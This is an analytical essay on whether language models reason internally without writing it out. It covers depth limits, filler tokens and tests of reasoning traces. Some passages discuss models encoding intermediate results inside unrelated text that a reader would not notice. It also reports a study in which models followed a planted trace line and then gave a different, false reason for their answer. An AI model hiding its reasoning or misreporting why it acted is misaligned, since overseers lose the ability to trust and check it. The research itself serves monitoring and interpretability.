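The formula also works for averages. Hagendorff and Fabi state 13 of the 18 main scores in their text, and because Grok-2 came second, none of the other five can be higher than its score. The average on the main test was therefore at most about 55%. With 86.5% on the reversed test, the average *k* is at most about 41%. By this rough measure, a typical model in early 2025 worked out the right clause on at most about four items in ten.

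However, the average doesn't show how any particular model performed. If GPT-4.5 had scored 25% on the reversed test, the overall average could still have been 86.5%, provided the others averaged about 90%. That is unlikely, but ruling it out requires adding up the two scores for each model. Hagendorff and Fabi plot the reversed scores for each model, but they base their argument on the average.

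### Solving the problem but staying in English

A model might also work out that the German clause is true and reply in English anyway, which the formula for *k* would count as a failure to solve the problem. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well someone tells two kinds of case apart (sensitivity) from how readily they give one of the two responses (the criterion). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to a model's decision whether to act. It describes two models that scored 65% and 64% on a test of when to use a software tool, although one rarely used the tool and the other used it on most questions.

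For the language test, let *H* be the proportion of items on which a model switches when it should, and *F* the proportion on which it switches when it shouldn't. *H* is its main score and *F* is 100% minus its reversed score. The sensitivity *d*′ and the criterion *c* are

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A positive *c* means that the model is reluctant to switch.

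Suppose one model scores 75% on the main test and 90% on the reversed one, while another scores 35% and 99%. The first has a *d*′ of 1.96 and a *c* of 0.30, and the second has a *d*′ of 1.94 and a *c* of 1.36. Their *d*′ values mean they are about equally good at telling which clause is true, but the second has a much stronger bias toward staying in English. Their *k* values are 65% and 34%, which makes the first look almost twice as good.

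The two measures disagree because they make different assumptions about mistakes, and the scores alone can't show which is right. The formula for *d*′ also assumes two bell curves of equal width. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three small models on factual questions and found unequal widths under all 42 conditions. If the widths also differ in the language test, comparisons of *d*′ between models with very different criteria are only approximate.

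A simple control would help more than a better formula. The tester can give the model the same tasks with a plain instruction to respond in German and no problem to solve. If the second model responds in German only 40% of the time, then 35% on the main test is close to the best it could do. If it responds in German every time, then the problem itself must cause its failures on the main test.

Even recent models don't always obey such an instruction. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) uses the term "language confusion" for replies in a language other than the one requested, such as English. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in English, Spanish and Chinese. When the instructions, the source text and the requested reply were all in one language, 97.5% of replies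 were in the right language. When only the requested reply was in a different language, this fell to 86.0%. The scoring was strict, since a single English word such as "Room" in a Chinese reply counted as a failure. The share of replies with the right meaning fell less, from 92.0% to 88.0%, so a reply in the wrong language is poor evidence that the model couldn't do the task.

Dong and colleagues also used two controls that would suit the language test. They asked about the same tool in opposite situations, such as a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one, which changed the answer but not the knowledge required. A tester could pair each language item with a copy that has "less" in place of "greater". They also reworded questions so that "no" meant acting, and found that four of 16 models had seemed cautious about acting largely because they tended to answer "no". A tester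 could write the whole item in German and make English the language to switch to. A model that tends to stay in the language of the prompt would then err by answering in German, while a model that favours English would still err by answering in English.

### Harder sums

Hagendorff and Fabi also tested whether the models did worse as the problems got harder. They wrote 500 items that told the model to respond in English if a sum equaled a stated number, and otherwise in another language. The numbers in the sums grew from single digits to more than a million. The stated number was always wrong, by about 20%.

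Performance fell by an average of 26 percentage points when the problems used larger numbers. It fell by 65.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 48 for Llama 3.1 405B, but by only 5.9 for GPT-4.5, which averaged 95.4%. These drops are some of the better evidence in the study that models were solving the problems, because a fixed habit of switching languages or staying in the same one wouldn't depend on the size of the numbers.

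A high score on this test doesn't show that a model added the numbers exactly. If an item gives 1,280 as the sum of 412 and 655, a model can reject it by adding 400 and 650. Every item also called for a switch, so a model that always switched would have scored 100% however large the numbers were. GPT-4o mini averaged 85.8% and fell by only 9.9 points, and Hagendorff and Fabi suspect it used a shortcut.

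The paper takes GPT-3.5 Turbo's average of 0.6% to mean that it couldn't solve any of the items. But a model that couldn't add and guessed would have been right about half the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always failed to switch languages, so its score doesn't show whether it could do the sums. An even mix of true and false sums would have helped with both models, because a model that always switched or always stayed would then have gotten half the items wrong.

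### Items that force a second step

Hagendorff and Fabi say their arithmetic items require several steps, because a model has to work out two sums, compare them and choose a language. But the two clauses contradict each other, so the model needs to judge only one of them. In the example it doesn't need to add, because 7 is greater than 5 and 4 is greater than 2. A better item would compare 9 + 3 with 5 + 8, where the side with the largest number has the smaller sum.

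Many of the other items need no calculation. A model whose training data included the fact that sound travels faster in solids can recognise the true clause and answer in the language named beside it. The model still has to connect the fact with the instruction, but it doesn't have to find an intermediate result that the prompt leaves out.

Researchers who study two-step questions have thought more about such shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" without working out the year, because it has often seen her name near that country's. They therefore left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

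A tester can turn this kind of question into a language test, for example by telling a model to respond in the main language of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year the French actor Jean Dujardin was born. He was born in 1972, when the Games were in Munich, so the reply should be in German, which the prompt doesn't name. A reply in French suggests that the model went by the actor's nationality, and a reply in English suggests that it kept to the language of the prompt. The tester should check in separate conversations that the model knows the year and the host.

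Later models are better at questions like this when they answer in the ordinary way. In the blog post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He chose questions with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. Answering immediately, GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Because Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any reply with a reasoning trace as wrong. He thinks there is a small chance that some reasoning went undetected and inflated the score.

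Failures can also mislead. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models on invented facts, such as who married whom and where each spouse was born. The models knew the facts but did no better than chance when they had to combine two of them immediately. They succeeded when both facts appeared together in the prompt.

A tester can put invented facts in the prompt so that the test doesn't depend on the model's memory. The prompt might state that Russ is married to Hay and Ada to Finn, that Hay speaks German and Finn speaks Polish, and that the model should respond in the language of Russ's spouse. With eight couples and eight languages, a model that picked a language at random would be right one time in eight. To do better, it has to connect Russ to Hay and Hay to German, though it could do so without silently saying "Hay".

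## Problems with more steps than the system can take at once

The design of language models gives a reason to think that some questions require intermediate steps. This reason is better than the one behind the earlier probes, which relied on how people seem to answer them, because a machine may answer differently. In some problems, each step needs the result of the one before, and a forward pass has only a fixed number of layers. If such a problem is long enough, no amount of training will let a model solve it reliably in a single pass, so the model has to write something down before it answers.

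### Why layers limit the number of steps

A layer updates all the tokens in parallel, but it can use only what the layers below it have computed. A network with 60 layers can therefore do a huge number of calculations in one forward pass, but it has only about 60 rounds to do them in, each building on the last. A longer prompt increases the number of calculations in each round, but not the number of rounds.

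A model can get around this limit by writing before it answers. Each token it writes enters the bottom layer of the next forward pass, so a result computed only in the top layer becomes available to every layer. A model that writes 200 tokens before its answer goes through all its layers about 200 more times.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much writing out steps helps transformers, the type of network that nearly all chatbots use. They compared the number of steps a transformer may write with *n*, the length of the problem.

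| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
| About log *n* (10 for a problem of 1,000 tokens) | Perhaps slightly more |
| About *n* | Also any problem of following a machine through a fixed set of states |
| Up to a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² | Everything an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of *n* |

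A board game illustrates the third row. If a counter moves between eight squares according to a list of instructions, a model that writes down the counter's square after each instruction can follow a list of any length, but one that must answer immediately will lose track of the counter once the list is long enough.

The limit in the first row applies to problems that grow, so it can't be used to predict how many steps it takes for a particular model to fail. It assumes that the network stores its numbers with limited precision and that circuits of fixed depth are weaker than somewhat deeper ones, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. Given these assumptions, the limit holds however developers train the network. The last two rows are a less secure guide to real models, because they show only that a transformer with the right weights and a slightly altered design could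 solve these problems. Merrill and Sabharwal note that training might not find those weights.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, studied average accuracy, because a model that can't always be right might still be right 99% of the time. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach. They prove that no transformer can beat this ceiling if its written steps are replaced with text that doesn't depend on them. In one task, the model reads a list of rotations and names the final orientation of an object that has 60 possible orientations. If the unproved assumption about circuits is true, the ceiling for long lists is one in 60, the same as guessing.

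He and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. Those that wrote down the result of every rotation got all their answers right, even with 128 rotations. Those that wrote nothing down began to fail after about eight rotations with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. The limit grew with the number of layers, as the theory predicts, but the networks handled far more than one rotation per layer.

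### Following a table five times

A smaller puzzle shows how a network can take more steps than it has layers. This table sends each number from 1 to 8 to another:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

If we start at 3 and apply the table five times, we go to 6, 1, 8, 2 and finally 4. A person who did this without a pencil would probably say the numbers silently along the way.

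The chance score depends on how the tester makes the tables. If the tester shuffles the bottom row at random, five steps from 3 lead back to 3 a quarter of the time, so a model that always answered "3" would score 25%. The tester should keep only the tables in which 3 and the five numbers that follow it are all different. That leaves 15,120 of the 40,320 possible shuffles, and a model that always gives the same answer other than 3 will then score about 14% (one in seven).

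A model can also raise its score without finishing the puzzle. After *k* steps, it can rule out the starting number and the *k* numbers it has reached since, so a guess among the rest will be right with probability

1 / (7 − *k*)

A model that took four steps and then guessed would score 33%. The tester therefore needs a score well above 33% to conclude that the model often gets to the fifth step.

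Memorised answers are of little use if the tester shuffles a new table for every question. Nobody has written about this particular table, and its answer, 4, is wrong for most other tables. A tester who thinks a model might have memorised 15,120 tables can use 20 numbers, which can be shuffled in more than two quintillion ways.

The model doesn't have to take the five steps one at a time, however. It can first combine the table with itself to find where two steps lead from every number, and then combine the result with itself to find where four steps lead:

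| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one step | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| After two steps | 2 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| After four steps | 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Four steps take 3 to 2, and one more step takes 2 to 4. This method needs three rounds instead of five. In general, *k* steps need about log₂ *k* rounds, so ten rounds are enough for 1,000 steps. Each round involves more work because the model has to fill in all eight columns, but a network can fill them in at the same time. The small transformers probably combined rotations in a similar way, which would explain how eight layers could follow about 110 rotations.

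Applying one table many times also becomes easier once the model detects that the path repeats. In this table, a path that starts at 3 returns to 3 every eight steps, so it is back at 3 after 1,000 steps. A tester who wants a long problem should therefore give a different table for each step, much as He and colleagues gave a list of different rotations.

The blog post *ChatGPT* (2023) tests ChatGPT on a similar problem, using an invented function that halves even numbers and turns an odd number *x* into 5*x* + 7. When told to apply it seven times to 1 and give only the answer, ChatGPT ignored the instruction and wrote out a list of mostly wrong numbers before giving 644. When told to show its working, it correctly reached 31. The post concludes that ChatGPT had no inner monologue, but this was a poor test of an immediate answer because ChatGPT wrote out other numbers first. A later note on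 the post says that newer systems' reasoning traces are a kind of inner monologue.

He and colleagues gave their rotation task to Qwen3 models in ordinary language, with a table for each rotation. With four rotations, the largest model was right 62% of the time when it could write a reasoning trace. Without one, none of the models exceeded 3%, and chance was 1.7%. This result fits the theory, but the models probably didn't fail because they ran out of layers, since they did just as badly on two easier versions of the task that a circuit of fixed depth can solve for lists of any length. They were apparently bad at using these tables at all in a single pass.

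Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on a similar test in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. Greenblatt gave it a table for each step, such as a list of Nobel Prize winners by year, so it only had to match entries. When he repeated the question and the tables in the prompt, it answered every two-step and three-step question correctly and more than 75% of the four-step ones. This is probably the closest test to the table puzzle that anyone has run on a recent model, although each step used a different kind of fact.

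### Questions that join two facts

A tester can also leave out the tables and rely on facts the model already knows. "In what year was the author of *Middlemarch* born?" can be answered in two steps, from the book to George Eliot and from Eliot to 1819. A model might not need both steps, because many pages about *Middlemarch* give Eliot's dates and it could have learned to go straight from the title to the year. It could also guess a plausible decade from the novel's publication date.

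Yang and colleagues left out questions like this, and Greenblatt joined facts that nobody would have a reason to mention together. One of his questions is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year you get by adding rubidium's atomic number to 1900. That number is 37, so the answer is the 1937 winner, Roger Martin du Gard, but a text is unlikely to mention both him and rubidium. Greenblatt also avoided phrases like "the 17th US president", because that phrase appears so often with Andrew Johnson's name that a model may treat it as another name for him.

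Invented facts rule out memorized answers more strictly than real facts do, but they may also make the task harder. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Failure with invented facts is therefore weak evidence about what a model can do with facts it learned in ordinary training.

Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60% on Greenblatt's two-step questions to 34% on the three-step ones. No model did clearly better than chance with four steps. If Gemini had the same chance of completing every step, its 60% on two steps would imply about 77% per step (√0.6), and we would expect 46% on three steps and 36% on four. The actual scores fell faster, as they would if the model were running out of layers, although the longer questions may also have used harder facts.

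Another of Greenblatt's experiments separates the effect of more facts from the effect of more consecutive steps. He asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. A model can recall both numbers at the same time and then add them. Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these sums right. Greenblatt then asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the sum. This adds only one easy fact, but the model needs the total before it can recall the element. Opus 4.5 got 7.3% of these right, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89% to 36%.

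This is some of the best evidence that having to take steps in a row makes immediate answers difficult. But Opus 4.5 answered more than 75% of four-step questions correctly when the tables were in its prompt, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. Recalling a fact may use more layers than finding it in the prompt.

### How hard a problem models can answer immediately

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt measured how well models could solve mathematics problems without writing anything before the answer. He first tried well-known competition problems, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% of them right. But it did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones, which suggests it had memorized the answers. So he put together 907 less familiar problems, mostly from competitions for American middle schools and Hungarian high schools.

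Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the new problems when it had to answer immediately, and 91% when it could reason in writing first. This time it did worse on harder problems, as we would expect if it was solving them. When each problem appeared five times in the prompt, it solved about half of those that would take a strong high-school competitor three to four minutes. Opus 4.5 estimated these times itself, so they are rough.

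Opus 4.5 solved a problem that asks in how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. The answer is 105. Opus 4.5 may never have seen this question, but the number of ways to pair eight things is a standard result, so it might have remembered the result and needed only to recognise that it applied. Yet it failed to say how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11, which is easy to find by listing them. A new question keeps a model from remembering the whole solution, but the model can still remember a useful part.

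The same doubt applies to the results of He and colleagues on a set called MATH-500. When they removed the reasoning traces of four open models, the models still got 13% to 33% of the problems right. The researchers take this to be the share the models can solve in one pass. But MATH-500 comes from one of the sets on which Greenblatt found signs of memorisation, so the models may have recalled some of those answers from memory.

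Random arithmetic is safer. Greenblatt generated expressions with five to seven operations, such as

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where // means dividing and rounding down. The answer is 2,034. A model can work out 77 − −56 on the side, but the other five operations have to happen in order. Opus 4.5 got 46% of these expressions right, although nobody could have memorised them and a guess would almost never be correct. It must have done several operations in its activations, though it may have combined some of them, as with the tables.

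### Meaningless text and repeated questions

Greenblatt also tested whether models do better when some meaningless text comes between the question and the answer. He added a count such as "1 2 3" up to a set number, or repeated the question several times. Researchers call such added text filler. It gives the model more tokens to process but tells it nothing new about the problem. These are the scores on 600 of the arithmetic expressions:

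| Model | Question once | Question ten times | Counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% | 10.3% |

Repeating the question helped the stronger models a lot but barely helped the weaker ones. Gemini 3 Pro's drop with counting is probably misleading, because the count may have made it write more reasoning traces, and Greenblatt marked replies containing them as wrong.

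An earlier study, *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, reports that filler didn't help GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), describe similar results for GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, but warn that larger models might behave differently. Their caution was justified, since Greenblatt later found a measurable benefit in models as old as Claude Opus 3.

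He and colleagues explain why filler can't replace written steps. The count is the same whatever the problem, so it doesn't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. The extra tokens let the model do more calculations side by side but not in more rounds, which they describe as adding width and not depth. Filler therefore can't lift a model above the ceiling of a task.

That doesn't conflict with Greenblatt's results, because a model may already be well below the ceiling. In arithmetic, the extra tokens could give it more computation for working out separate brackets. Repeating the question may also help because a token can draw only on the tokens before it. The network processes the start of the first copy without access to the end, but every word in the second copy can draw on the whole question.

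Filler helped with more than arithmetic. Counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on the two-step factual questions and from 18% to 34% on the three-step ones. It is less clear why filler helps when the model has to find facts in order. The extra tokens may allow several attempts at recalling a fact, or the model may not have been using all of its layers effectively.

The type of filler hardly mattered. On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 51% with counting, 50% with rows of dots and 51% with lorem ipsum, compared with 45% without filler. So the improvement can't come from anything useful in the added words. The model does extra work while it processes them, but they don't reveal what that work is.

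### Solving one problem while writing about something else

A proposed test checks whether a chatbot can work on a problem while writing about something else. The tester chooses a problem that the model usually gets wrong when it answers immediately. In a new conversation, the tester tells the model to think about the problem while it writes 50 words on an unrelated subject, and then to give the answer. If it now does better, it seems to have worked on the problem while writing.

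Apparently no one has published results for this exact test. In the language test by Hagendorff and Fabi, the model also replies on an unrelated subject, but it has to solve the problem before it starts to write. Greenblatt's filler results make some improvement plausible, since unrelated text can help even when the tester supplies it. But he mentions other research in which models had very little control over their internal states, so telling the model to think about the problem may add nothing.

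An improvement could mean that the 50 words served as filler, or that the model encoded intermediate results in them. For example, a six-word opening sentence could record that the model had reached 6 in the table, while a reader would see only a paragraph about gardening. These encoded steps would let the model go beyond the limit of a single pass.

To tell the two apart, the tester can paste a paragraph the model wrote while working on one table into a conversation about a different table. If the model does as well with the pasted paragraph as with the one it wrote for that table, the wording didn't carry any results and the paragraph was only filler. If the score falls, the wording probably mattered. He and colleagues used the same idea when they replaced models' reasoning traces with unrelated text.

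The tester should also try the task without telling the model to think about the problem. If the model improves just as much, the result is another case of filler helping, not evidence that a model can choose to think about one thing while it writes about another.

### What a right or wrong answer shows

If a model keeps solving new tables immediately, it must be working out the answers in its activations. This is much stronger evidence of intermediate steps than a correct rhyme or the last word of an answer, because the tester has ruled out memory and knows the chance score. But the steps needn't be in words, since the model could represent 6 as a column in the table.

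The model may not go through the numbers a person would say. Someone following the table from 3 reaches 8 on the third step. A model that combined the table with itself would compute where 3 leads after two, four and five steps, and it could get the answer right without working out that three steps lead to 8. Researchers have found intermediate results in models' activations in some other tasks, but we can't tell from a correct answer alone which ones to expect.

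A wrong answer shows less than a right one, because the model may have run out of layers or training may not have taught it to use the ones it has. For example, He and colleagues trained some small transformers to write down only every second or every fourth result. These models did no better than chance, even though other networks of a similar size could follow many rotations in one pass. A model with some inner speech could also fail the test if it said the first few numbers silently and then ran out of layers.

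The depth argument is better at detecting hidden writing. Suppose a chatbot is given a different table for each of 10,000 steps, shows no working and nearly always answers correctly. If it is an ordinary transformer with far too few layers for the task, it has probably written a hidden reasoning trace or run a program. The tester needs to know how the system is built, because some newer designs pass their activations back through the layers without turning them into text. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from Redwood Research, proposes a measure of how much step-by-step work a system can do without writing anything readable, based on the longest series of calculations that doesn't pass through readable text. The larger this measure, the longer a problem has to be before a correct answer is good evidence of hidden writing.

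## Systems that write to themselves before answering

text-davinci-003 answered Mann and Gregory's questions without writing anything to itself first, though people already knew how to make such models write out their working. Buckner (2025), in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, cites a test in which the slightly older text-davinci-002 raised its score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7% when the prompt included a phrase such as "Let's think step by step".

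Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to write to themselves before answering, without being asked. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues describe the usual method in *Position* (2025). The model writes a reasoning trace and then an answer, and software checks whether the answer is correct, but typically not whether the trace is. Training then makes the model more likely to write whatever led to correct answers.

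A chatbot that writes to itself before answering can easily pass many of Mann and Gregory's tests. If it is asked for only the last word of an answer, it can write the whole answer in its trace and copy out the last word. The words between the question and the answer then exist as text, and the dispute is about whether they count as inner speech.

### Whether a trace fits the definition

Mann and Gregory's definition requires inner speech to be internal. A trace is internal only in a loose sense, since the model reads it back much as a person might read back a note. For Comșa and Shanahan, being hidden from the user is enough. By that standard, o1's trace is internal because OpenAI hides it and shows at most a summary, while DeepSeek-R1's is external because DeepSeek shows it in full. It would be odd if changing what the user sees could give a system inner speech or take it away. *Propositional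 Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead compares written steps to a person thinking out loud, and reserves the comparison with inner speech for models that use intermediate steps without outputting them.

Most traces clearly have linguistic structure, since they consist of sentences. Traces from an early version of DeepSeek-R1 mixed English and Chinese, but they were still linguistic. The case for linguistic structure is weaker for designs that pass activations instead of words from step to step, such as the chain of continuous thought described in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025).

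Kambhampati and colleagues doubt that the words in a trace mean what they seem to mean. A person who says "aha" has usually just realised something, but the researchers argue that a model has no internal state that could change in this way, because its next forward pass differs from the last only by one extra token. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) similarly concludes that traces seem to help models without having a meaning that a reader can rely on. These are good reasons not to treat a trace as an accurate record of how a model reached its answer, but weaker reasons to deny that it is inner speech, because the definition doesn't require silent words to be true or useful.

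The definition also requires an agent. Buckner doesn't think language models are agents, and calls them "agent smoothies", blended from the writing of millions of people with different views. Comșa and Shanahan treat each reply as the work of a single entity, which would give the trace an author, though perhaps one that exists only for that turn.

### Using a trace without reporting it

The definition's last requirement is that the system can access the words. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both whether models use a trace and whether they report it. The researchers asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and Einstein appeared in over 99% of the answers. They then inserted a line at the start of the trace, as though the model had written it, telling the model to leave Einstein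 out. In the plausible version, the reason was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. In the extreme version, it was that he was human and the model hated humans. Afterwards, they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned him.

The table shows the averages for 50 such questions, with 100 attempts at each.

| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Extreme reason admitted | Plausible reason admitted |
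|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The models clearly used the planted line, but they often gave another reason for the omission, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. The admission rates may be too low, however. The paper describes the follow-up question as one for cases where the item was missing, but it reports a follow-up for every altered trace. If every altered trace did get one, DeepSeek-R1 often had to explain the absence of a name that was in its list. Counting only the lists without the name could raise its admission rate from 35.3% to as much as 63%, but would raise its rate for the extreme reason from 5.1% to only about 7%.

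Qwen3-235B reported the plausible reason about four times as often as the extreme one, hating humans. It could evidently report the contents of its trace, so omitting the extreme reason doesn't show that it lacked access to the trace.

The planted line also complicates the phrase "generated by an agent". When Hao and colleagues put such a line in the user's message, the model attributed it to the user. When they put it in the trace, the model wrote "I should avoid Lincoln", as if the idea were its own. A line that the model didn't generate can therefore function like one it generated.

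### Language models as the inner voice of a larger system

Buckner avoids the question of whether a chatbot is an agent by proposing that a language model could supply the inner speech of a larger system. One of his examples is Inner Monologue, a robot system from Google. One program describes the scene in words, a language model plans an action, and another program reports whether the action worked. All three add text to a shared prompt, which the language model uses to plan the next action. When researchers made a block too heavy to lift and hinted at why the robot had failed, the language model proposed finding a lighter one.

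In another of his examples, GPT-4 played a game that requires combining four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. It succeeded 7.3% of the time on its own. When software had it write several possible steps, judge them and continue from the promising ones, it succeeded 74% of the time. The software did part of the work, but it worked on sentences the model had written.

In both systems, text does some of what psychologists think inner speech does for people, such as keeping track of a plan. But it only partly fits Mann and Gregory's definition, because people can also type into the robot's shared prompt.

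Buckner has reservations too. He regards inner speech as one strategy among several, because people who report little of it can still reason. He also allows that the other parts of a system might not understand the text well enough to use it. His proposal can therefore succeed only if changing the text changes how the system acts.

### GPT-4o alone with a set of blocks

Vygotsky's theory starts from children's audible self-talk, which psychologists call private speech. Liang, Tay and Dennis (2026), in *Private speech*, looked for it in GPT-4o, which doesn't write a reasoning trace. They avoided reasoning models because developers train those models to write down their steps, so their self-talk would be no surprise.

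Researchers told GPT-4o that it was a three- or four-year-old child, alone in a room with blocks on the floor and nobody to talk to. It then wrote 20 short replies in a row, with its earlier replies included in each prompt. They ran eight trials and removed descriptions of actions, which left 509 utterances, such as "Ooo, blocky!" Two of the researchers sorted the utterances into ten categories taken from research on children, including plans, commands to oneself and descriptions of the surroundings or task.

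Liang and colleagues compared the share of GPT-4o's utterances in each category with the shares in two studies of children aged three and four. The correlation was 0.01 with a 2003 study by Winsler and colleagues, and 0.93 with a 2021 study by Uçar and Sofu. The two studies had a correlation of only 0.13 with each other. Liang and colleagues think the tasks explain the difference. The children in the earlier study had a set goal and received help, while those in the later one played freely, as GPT-4o was pretending to do.

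The 0.93 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because one large category can dominate a correlation based on ten numbers. Descriptions of the surroundings or task made up 48.8% of GPT-4o's utterances and were also unusually common in the 2021 study. In an invented example, a model and a group of children each put 50% of their remarks in that category. In the other nine, the model has 10, 2, 8, 1, 9, 3, 7, 4 and 6%, and the children have 2, 10, 1, 8, 3, 9, 4, 7 and 6%. The correlation is 0.92 even though the percentages differ in eight of those nine categories.

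The prompt also encourages narration. Liang and colleagues concede that critics could see the utterances as echoes of children's stories in the training text. GPT-4o had to write 20 replies, whereas a child can play in silence. It also had no real blocks, so nothing it wrote could help it build anything. A useful control would be to ask GPT-4o for a story about a child playing alone and sort the child's lines into the same categories. If the categories appeared in similar proportions, the original experiment probably measured how GPT-4o writes child characters.

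In a smaller experiment, Liang and colleagues told GPT-3.5-Turbo-instruct, OpenAI's replacement for text-davinci-003, to recall lists of 100, 200 and 300 items in order. They didn't set a scene that invited self-talk, but the model sometimes added remarks such as "its a more challenge" and "as best you can". It recalled a list of seven items easily and made no remarks. Liang and colleagues compare this to children, who talk to themselves most when a task is hard.

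But they don't report how often the remarks appeared or whether they helped the model recall anything. A model that loses its place in a list of 300 items still has to write something, and it will likely produce stray phrases from its training text. "As best you can", for example, sounds like an instruction to somebody else. To find out whether a remark helps, a tester could have the model continue the list many times from the same point, half the time after the remark and half after an equally long phrase about something else. If the model recalled more items after the remark, the comparison with children would be much more convincing.

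### Testing whether the answer depends on the trace

The simplest way to test a reasoning trace is to remove it. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about twice as many mathematics problems when it reasoned in writing first as when it answered immediately. But the comparison doesn't show that the model used what it wrote, since even meaningless filler can raise a score.

A tester can also cut the trace short. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped traces on multiple-choice questions at various points and made the model answer immediately. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read each partial trace and judge whether it had reached an answer. On fairly easy questions that mainly test recall, DeepSeek-R1 could often give its eventual answer near the start, well before Gemini could find one in the text. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's early answers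 were close to chance and improved as the trace went on.

Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how quickly accuracy improved for a model's forced answers and for Gemini's reading of the trace. A figure near zero means that the two improved at about the same pace. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 0.505 on the easier questions and 0.010 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.334 and 0.185. The same model can therefore hardly need its trace for one question and depend on it for another, so a tester has to check this with the questions actually used.

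They also found that remarks like "aha", along with changes of direction, appeared almost only in responses where a classifier that read the model's activations detected large shifts in the answer the model was heading for. This is evidence against the remarks being mere imitation, although they didn't consistently occur at the same moment as the shifts.

A more precise method is to alter one step at a time. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in a step and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's final answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, then averaged the two effects:

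score = ½(|*p*₁ − *p*₂| + |*p*₃ − *p*₄|)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities with the original and the altered step when the earlier steps are intact, and *p*₃ and *p*₄ are the same probabilities when they are not. Suppose the four values are 0.95, 0.93, 0.40 and 0.10. Altering the step lowers the probability by only 0.02 when the earlier steps are intact but by 0.30 when they are not, and the step's score is 0.16.

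On a set of competition mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. The label may be too harsh for early steps, because the model has to answer immediately after the step being tested. A step that sets up an equation may score low because the model can't yet solve the problem either way. Still, many steps seem dispensable, since another model kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lower-scoring half of the steps from its traces.

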